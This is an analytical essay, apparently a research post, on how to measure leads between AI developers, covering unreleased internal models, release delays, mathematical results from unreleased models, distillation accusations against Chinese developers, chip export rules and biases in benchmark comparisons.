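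For the same release delay, faster progress also means a larger gap between a company's best model and its best public one. At the ECI's trend of 14 points a year, a three-month delay produces a gap of 3.5 points. If a company progressed twice as fast, the gap would be 7 points.

### Mythos Preview and o3

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before giving staff wide access to the first early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, who could use it to defend important software. It held the model back because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, although the company's safety policy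 did not require this.

The general public got a comparable model on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff, when the company released Claude Fable 5. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 166. That is about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April. Which company was ahead at this level depends on the date the analyst uses for Anthropic:

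| Date used for Anthropic | Position relative to GPT-5.5 Pro's release |
|---|---|
| 9 June, general release of Fable 5 | 47 days behind |
| 7 April, restricted launch of Mythos Preview | 16 days ahead |
| 24 February, first internal use of Mythos Preview | 58 days ahead |

The last row corrects only Anthropic's side, and OpenAI also had its model before the release. The biosecurity group SecureBio began testing versions of GPT-5.5 on 2 April, so OpenAI's delay was at least 21 days if the Pro version was equally far along. Treating Anthropic's 47-day deficit as a negative lead, the formula gives

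−47 + 105 − 21 = 37 days

Anthropic's deficit becomes a lead of up to 37 days. That lead would be shorter if the version Anthropic had in February was weaker than the one it announced in April, and it would disappear if OpenAI's staff already had GPT-5.5 Pro on 24 February. The public record does not establish which company was first, but it does show that the 47 days between the public releases are a poor measure of how far apart the companies are.

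A developer can release a model to the public and still withhold some of its capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, plus safeguards that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirects higher-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. After 9 June, the public therefore still had roughly the hacking abilities of Opus 4.8, and the delay in releasing the stronger abilities continued. The same was true of building frontier models, the work a rival would most want help with.

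OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. This 117-day delay was longer than Mythos Preview's six weeks. Epoch AI records both dates for o3, and the choice between them changes OpenAI's measured lead. Moonshot first passed o3's ECI score of 147.3 with Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. Counting Moonshot's own delay, which is unknown, would reduce the second figure. The score is also for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, and the December version may have been weaker.

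### How long companies hold models back

Few companies publish when their staff start using a model, but many system cards mention when outside testers got access. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled these dates with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. Testers can only receive a version that already exists, so the time from their access to the public release is a minimum for the release delay.

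| Model | Earliest outside access | Public release | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
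| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

The minimum delays are mostly longer for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but that may only be because OpenAI invites testers earlier. If these minimums were the actual delays, correcting for them would change a lead between the two companies by at most three weeks for the models of 2025 and 2026. The true delays could differ by much more. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used inside their companies before release, and nobody outside knows for how long.

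There is even less evidence about other developers. miclchen's list has one entry for Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks", and none for Chinese companies. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the gap between American and Chinese developers, which would raise the estimate for Kimi K3 from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.4–6.3 months. The extra month is a guess about two groups of companies, and it does not show how Moonshot's delay compares with any one American company's.

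Delays before release seem to have shortened after 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the period of internal use at about six months for GPT-4, at least three weeks for GPT-5 and six weeks for Mythos Preview. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the GPT-5 figure covers only METR's evaluation and OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer.

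In 2026, however, there were signs that the gap between internal and public models was widening. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. When it published its chart on 4 December, the August model shown there had been internal for more than three months. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap to widen if companies fear that releasing a model would speed up their competitors' research.

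*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it internal, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. New releases would then show what the company could sell at a profit, and the large model would have no release date.

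Outsiders could correct for delays if companies reported on their internal models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice specifies which details about these models companies should make public. They propose that companies report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. If scores came only every 90 days, outsiders could still misdate a capability by up to three months, which is longer than most recent leads between OpenAI and Anthropic, so the reports after each update would be more useful. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that rivals who learn a company is moving computing power to internal use may feel they have to speed up as well.

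### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by announcing what it has done. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model's construction produces at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

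A proof like this is in some ways better evidence than a benchmark score, because other mathematicians can check it and the model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The announcement therefore established that by 20 May at the latest, OpenAI had a model that could find this proof.

It is much harder to tell how capable the model was overall. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement gives neither the size of the collection nor the number of failures. If a model solves each of n problems with probability p, independently of the others, then

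chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 problems, a model that solves 1 percent of them on average has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a model that solves 5 percent has a 99 percent chance. Either model would probably give its developer a success to announce, so an announcement would raise the odds that the developer has the stronger model by a factor of only about 1.6. A count of successes and failures would distinguish the two models much better.

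Cost matters for the same reason, because a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by working for longer or making more attempts. The reported costs and working times differ enormously:

- In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a search for new attacks on encryption in which Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000. People stepped in mainly to tell it not to give up and to look for something worth publishing.
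- GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that had been open for about 50 years, in just under an hour. It used 64 copies working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.
- OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems for under $2,000 each at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI's Astra Model Solves Ten Long-Standing Mathematical Problems*.

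After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. These measurements help show how much computing this one problem requires, but they don't remove the selection effect, because OpenAI chose the problem after the model had solved it.

The ten Astra results are stronger evidence than a single proof because ten successes are harder to explain by luck. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 2 August that OpenAI had published a proof of each result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The results include the first example of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been an open question since 1999. Astra was still an internal model at the time. By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, so anyone who took the August announcement seriously had up to twelve weeks' warning of OpenAI's return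 to the top.

A famous result can come from a model that is already public. In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, which had been on general release for 40 days. Anyone who took the counterexample as a sign of an unreleased model would have overestimated Anthropic's lead. Unless the company names the model, such a result shows only that someone applied a good enough model to the right problem.

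Anthropic's most recent result did come from an internal model, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The article also reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

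OpenAI and Anthropic solved different problems, and each chose what to attempt and when to publish. The six months between OpenAI's announcement in May and Anthropic's in December therefore do not amount to a six-month lead for OpenAI. The best comparison would give both companies' models the same unsolved problems with the same budget. Once one company publishes a solution, a rival's later success on that problem is weaker evidence of its model's ability, because the model may have seen the answer in training or found it online.

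### What the time between releases can hide

Outsiders can also look for signs of unreleased models in the timing of a company's releases. A company that goes a long time without releasing a strong new model may be training a bigger one, since a model that needs four times as much computation takes four times as long to train on the same chips. It may also have finished a model and decided to withhold it, or stopped training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Some conclude that such a company is in trouble, but the gap alone does not show this.

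Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its public releases in early 2026 would have underestimated it. In Epoch AI's May data, Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored 155.3, and Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, scored 156.2. Anthropic seemed to be slowing down, because its public models improved by only 0.9 points in ten weeks, while the frontier's trend was 2.7 points over the same period. But for most of that time its staff were using Mythos Preview, which scored almost five points higher than Opus 4.7, a difference of about four months at the trend rate.

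Short intervals between releases can be equally misleading. Anthropic released Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8, but a model of about Fable 5's level had existed inside the company since the winter, so the public saw all at once a gain that had taken longer than twelve days to make.

Google's record shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart during the wait. Between February and October 2026, Google released nothing as close to the frontier as Gemini 3.1 Pro had been. In July, scaling01 still thought Google's trend did not look good, but three months later Gemini 4 Argon brought it back close to the frontier. Google may have had problems, but it was also building a much stronger model, and its public releases in July gave little sign of that.

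In July, scaling01 also suspected that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models over legal uncertainty. Scaling01 thought that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training and would have made the remaining gap obvious. OpenAI announced Astra's ten results about two weeks later, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 47 days after Kimi K3. The stronger models did exist or were close to completion in July, but their release does not show that legal uncertainty delayed them.

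### The case that little is hidden

Companies lose money when they hold a finished model back. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in June by Willison (2026), argued that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits fall. If rivals will match a model twelve weeks after it is ready, a six-week delay halves the time the company can charge a premium for it. This pressure would keep delays short and, if every company faces it, similar enough to cancel out when their public models are compared.

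Recent launches give some support to this argument. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model went through multiple weeks of testing before its limited preview began on 26 June. The general release followed 13 days later. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests because this allowed it to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, so Anthropic could sell nearly all of the model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones.

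The commercial argument is weaker for a model that is too expensive to serve to many customers or worth more as a research tool than as a product. It also assumes that the company is free to release the model. Ball was complaining about government limits on who could use the newest models, and such limits would lengthen American companies' release delays but not Moonshot's.

In September 2026, Lambert asked Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, what might explain the growing alarm among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic about AI speeding up its own development. Denain did not think they were seeing anything specific that justified much more worry than the public evidence did, but stressed that this was a judgement made without full information. The most striking figure the companies had published was that spending by OpenAI's researchers on Codex, its programming agent, was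 doubling every month. Denain thought this showed that researchers were getting a lot of value from the tool, but it could also reflect a switch from ChatGPT, spending on which the figure excluded.

Denain also described how a company's staff might get early warning of a jump in capability. The pretraining team might see a sharp rise in the capability it gets from the same amount of computing. Combining this with other teams' results, it could predict the jump before any finished model showed it. Very few outsiders see such figures, though METR saw some of Anthropic's when it assessed the company's research speed in October.

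Two months after the interview, OpenAI published its pretraining-loss figures, which are nearly this kind of data. They showed a speed-up that had begun in early 2026, so OpenAI's staff could have known of an important change before outsiders did. This counts against the idea that little is hidden, although faster improvement in predicting text does not establish that OpenAI was pulling ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI's employees know their own company's release delay but usually not Anthropic's, so they too have only half of the correction.

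## The view that today's gap is the wrong number

Even when correctly adjusted for release delays, a lead describes the gap between companies that are all working at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer think a different number matters when policymakers ask whether American companies can safely slow down. They consider what would happen if the United States and China reached no agreement and American companies slowed their development anyway. Chinese developers might then catch up, and how quickly they did would depend on where their progress comes from.

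tilmanr and Schaeffer split the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part arrives through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and the use of American models for research. Homegrown progress would continue if American companies stopped. Derived progress would eventually run out, since nobody can copy a model that does not exist.

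Two developers could each be five months behind the leader, one doing all its own research and the other copying each new model the leader releases. Every index would show the same gap for both. But if the leader stopped for a year, the first would pass it after five months, while the second would at best catch up.

### How distillation works

tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation the most attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems easier to prevent than the other channels. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. Training reduces this quantity:

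loss = average of −log(probability the student gives to the next token of the teacher's answer)

With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 2.3 if the student gave it a 10 percent chance and 0.1 if it gave it a 90 percent chance. The answers often contain every step of a solution, so the student gets worked examples of methods it would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

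| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of its teacher on MATH but trailed it by more than 22 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA Diamond. An analyst who measured a follower on MATH alone would therefore greatly underestimate how far behind it was.

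Evidence on general ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56 percent of comparisons. From this, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. If "several" means three to five, the follower would compete as if it had between about a third and a half of the leader's compute.

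Distillation also has limits that more data would not remove. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so the follower still has to build the system for this training and pay for the computing. A leader can also withhold its best model from the public.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

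Anthropic has accused four Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026. It added Alibaba in a 10 June letter to two senators, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, few enough that a single account might look like an ordinary customer.

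The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected the figures for all four companies in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. Applying that average to the other companies gives a rough idea of how much training data each could have collected.

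| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens at 7,700 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 220 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |

Developers can distill R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot would have had far more than that, and DeepSeek less. Anthropic's counts are minimums, and nobody outside the company has verified them. They also measure only how much text the companies obtained, and a student model can learn very little from badly chosen answers.

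MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it, which suggests that followers value the newest model in particular. If that is typical, a halt in American releases would deprive MiniMax of new models to query, although it could keep querying the old ones.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He described an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable could have influenced only the last stage of training, and older Claude models had more time to contribute.

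Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's claims. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

The most direct evidence that distillation matters comes from Z.ai, which may be losing access to it. The company planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account, and a late company has an incentive to blame others. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, which would be a homegrown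 gain if true.

### Chips abroad and the November rule

Chinese developers can smuggle restricted American chips into China or rent them in other countries. Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, probably for training. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post, but *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that its chief executive disagrees with the accusation.

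A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

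The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. This is less than 1 percent of the capacity that Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's Horinger site. At 30 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform the operations that went into Kimi K2.5, and newer flagships probably need more.

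The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company could rent smaller numbers of chips at unconnected sites, which would help it serve users and run small experiments. This would not help much with a large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's strength will depend on how many licences the government grants. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

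People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 came out 170 days apart, which is close to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed 14 weeks after K3, so it presumably counts as a smaller update.

A longer interval between releases increases the average gap even if each model is equally close to the frontier at launch. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind at release. If releases are six months apart, the backward-looking gap grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. If they are a year apart, the gap grows from four months to 16 and averages ten.

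Doubling the interval would not necessarily halve Moonshot's speed, because a model that takes a year to develop may bring a bigger improvement. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the same were true for Moonshot, losing half its compute would slow its research by 29 percent, and it would have to lose three quarters to fall to half speed.

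### Purchased environments, people and research help

Training environments, in which models learn by trial and error, provide something that distillation does not, and developers can buy them from outside firms. tilmanr and Schaeffer count the environments that Chinese developers buy from American sellers as part of the derived capability. There is no public figure for how many they buy. If American companies slowed down and ordered fewer, the sellers might make fewer new environments, but followers could keep using the ones they already had.

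Returning staff are probably few. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Pay is one likely reason, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Espionage could have a much larger effect, because a thief can take a whole model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithms. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points to a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employee accounts. A start-up's success suggests that a government could do the same, but it does not show that China has stolen a frontier model.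 Unlike distillation, a theft could eliminate the gap in a day without making the follower's own research any faster afterwards, except through help from the stolen model.

Chinese researchers can also use American models to write code and plan experiments. Epoch AI saw little benefit from such help in April even for the companies that own the models, so it is unlikely to have done more for outsiders with restricted access. This help is hard to distinguish from distillation, because a request to fix a training program looks the same whether the customer wants a working program or wants to train a model on the answer. SCSP notes that many customers reach American models through "transfer stations", services that pass on requests and hide who sent them, and that using one does not prove distillation.

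### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

A simple model shows why the homegrown share matters. It measures progress in months of the leader's normal progress and makes these assumptions:

- The follower is five months behind. While the leader works at full speed, the follower advances equally fast, so the gap is stable.
- Half of the follower's speed is homegrown. The other half rises and falls with the leader's speed.
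- The leader stops completely, and the follower loses the derived half of its speed on the same day.

The follower now gains half a month of progress each month, so it needs ten months to close a five-month gap. On the ECI, where a year of progress is 14 points, it starts 5.8 points behind and gains seven points a year, so it again needs ten months. If the leader resumes after four months, it still leads by three months.

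If the leader slows down without stopping, part of the derived progress continues. Let h be the homegrown share and s the fraction of its normal speed that the leader keeps. The follower's speed is h + (1 − h) × s, which exceeds the leader's by h × (1 − s). Therefore

months until the follower catches up = gap ÷ (h × (1 − s))

For a gap of five months, the formula gives these results:

| Homegrown share | Leader stops | Leader continues at half speed |
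|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 75% | 6.7 months | 13.3 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 25% | 20 months | 40 months |

The starting gap may now be longer than five months. A reader commenting on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, has an ECI score of 162, which GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded exactly six months earlier. With a six-month gap and a homegrown share of one half, the lead would last a year. Abu Baker argues that American companies could stop for a month without losing the lead to China. This holds in the model for any homegrown share, since a month's pause would shorten the lead by at most a month.

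Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. A five-month lead could last five years after the leader stopped only if no more than about 8 percent of the follower's progress came from its own work, which is hard to believe of companies that design their own models and training methods.

The assumption that derived progress stops at once is too favourable to the leader. When the leader stops development, its best models still exist, and a follower five months behind can still learn a lot from them. Suppose the follower continues at full speed until it is one month behind and only then drops to half speed. That takes four months, then two more, so the lead lasts six months, not ten. Cutting off access to the existing models when development stops could recover some of the four months lost.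 How easily American companies can block distillation therefore matters as much as how much of it takes place.

### Homegrown and derived progress are hard to separate

The homegrown share affects the result more than anything else in the model, and no public indicator measures it. Two followers with the same score can have very different shares, and SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation. The newsletter essay *America First* raises the same difficulty over Kimi K3. It quotes researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much each factor contributed, but says it is unclear how confident he would be in the figures.

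The shares may not add up to 100 percent. Distilled data is useful only to a company with the chips to train on it and engineers who can select the best answers, so losing one channel can make another less useful. A company that loses a channel can also find a substitute, as Z.ai says it did by getting more from a smaller model. Removing distillation and foreign chips together could therefore slow a follower by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

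The November rule will provide some evidence. If Moonshot keeps to its old interval, its next major model should appear around January 2027, and a delay until July would match its reported forecast. A late model would not show which channel mattered, because American companies are also tightening their safeguards against distillation, and training runs can fail for unrelated reasons. An on-time model would be more informative if Moonshot had really lost its overseas chips, because it would suggest that the homegrown share was high or that Moonshot had found a substitute.

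### Why the argument is weaker between American companies

The same reasoning applies less clearly to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They learn from one another through staff moves and published results, but each also does its own research at the frontier and has far more compute than the Chinese developers. If one stopped, the others would probably keep most of their speed. Going by release dates, OpenAI reached GPT-5.5 Pro's level 47 days before Anthropic. If OpenAI had then stopped and Anthropic had kept 90 percent of its speed, the lead would have lasted 52 days. Today's gap is therefore close to the right number for a pause by a single American company.

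Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can copy those with less, especially when the models are open, and *America First* says that several Chinese techniques have become central to the design of American models. Some of the leader's speed therefore comes from its followers' work. A leader that slowed down could regain its position more easily by using what its followers published in the meantime.

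A Chinese follower can also train on the answers of models from more than one American developer. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, Moonshot could train on GPT's answers instead of Claude's and would lose little of its derived progress. The longer leads in the model require every American frontier developer to slow down together.

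## Whether benchmark scores compare developers fairly

Any forecast of how long a lead would last starts from a measured gap, and most of these gaps come from benchmarks. A benchmark can make one developer look better than another for reasons that have little to do with capability, such as the developer having trained on the questions or the tester having run a rival's model badly. Most of the evidence on this compares open-weight with closed models, but several of these problems also affect comparisons between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

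### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them, either on purpose or by failing to filter them out of text collected from the web. The operators of a private benchmark withhold its questions from developers. In 2026, *How far behind are open models?* compared open with closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

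The study sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. Suppose the best closed-model score on a test rises from 28 to 42 percent on 1 January, crossing the thresholds at 30, 35 and 40. If one open model scores 37 percent on 1 June and another scores 44 percent on 1 September, the gap is five months at 30 and 35 and eight months at 40. The study would count the five-month gap once, because the same two models produced it at both thresholds.

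Few benchmarks test every important model, so the first model recorded crossing a score threshold may not have been the first able to. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have changed the gap much. The researchers overruled it in some cases where they thought it had rejected good data. This left about 110 gaps. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, which suggests that public tests are still informative even if they understate the distance between developers.

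The researchers suspect that developers of open models leave benchmark questions in their training data, train specifically to do well on public tests, or both. But secrecy is not the only difference between the two groups of benchmarks. All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category are private, for example, so open models may simply be weaker at reasoning. The study also acknowledges several biases, most of which would exaggerate the gap on private tests:

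| Source of bias | Benchmarks affected | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside companies may host open models with faults | Mainly private ones | Larger |
| Testers run more closed models than open ones | Any with uneven coverage | Larger |
| OpenAI has access to most FrontierMath problems | FrontierMath (private) | Larger |
| Questions reach closed developers through their own services | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Larger |
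| Open developers' own scores fill holes in the data | Humanity's Last Exam (public) | Smaller |

To keep their questions secret, testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through hosting companies that promise not to store data. A bug at one of these companies can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Closed developers also have an advantage if testers run more of their models, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky score, and each additional model is another chance to get one.

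OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and its access to the problems could exaggerate its lead over Anthropic, Google and open models. ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks have passed through commercial services and carry some risk of leakage, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Only six of the study's 17 benchmarks had a single independent evaluator running every model under comparable conditions. The true difference between public and private tests may therefore be smaller than the nearly twofold difference the study found.

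A government evaluation makes faulty hosting a less likely explanation. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud servers. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was working properly. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
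|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model was close to Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics tests but 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions were not public. This is consistent with developers training for public tests. However, the model was also 14 points behind on a public set of hacking challenges, so whether the questions are public can't fully explain the gaps. The science and mathematics tests are also so easy for these models that they leave little room for a gap.

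On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its own tests before seeing the results, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests changed DeepSeek's measured lag behind OpenAI by about six months.

### Government estimates and differences by field

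CAISI combines its tests using a simpler method related to the one behind the ECI. The method gives each question its own difficulty but no slope. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

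Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but it scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

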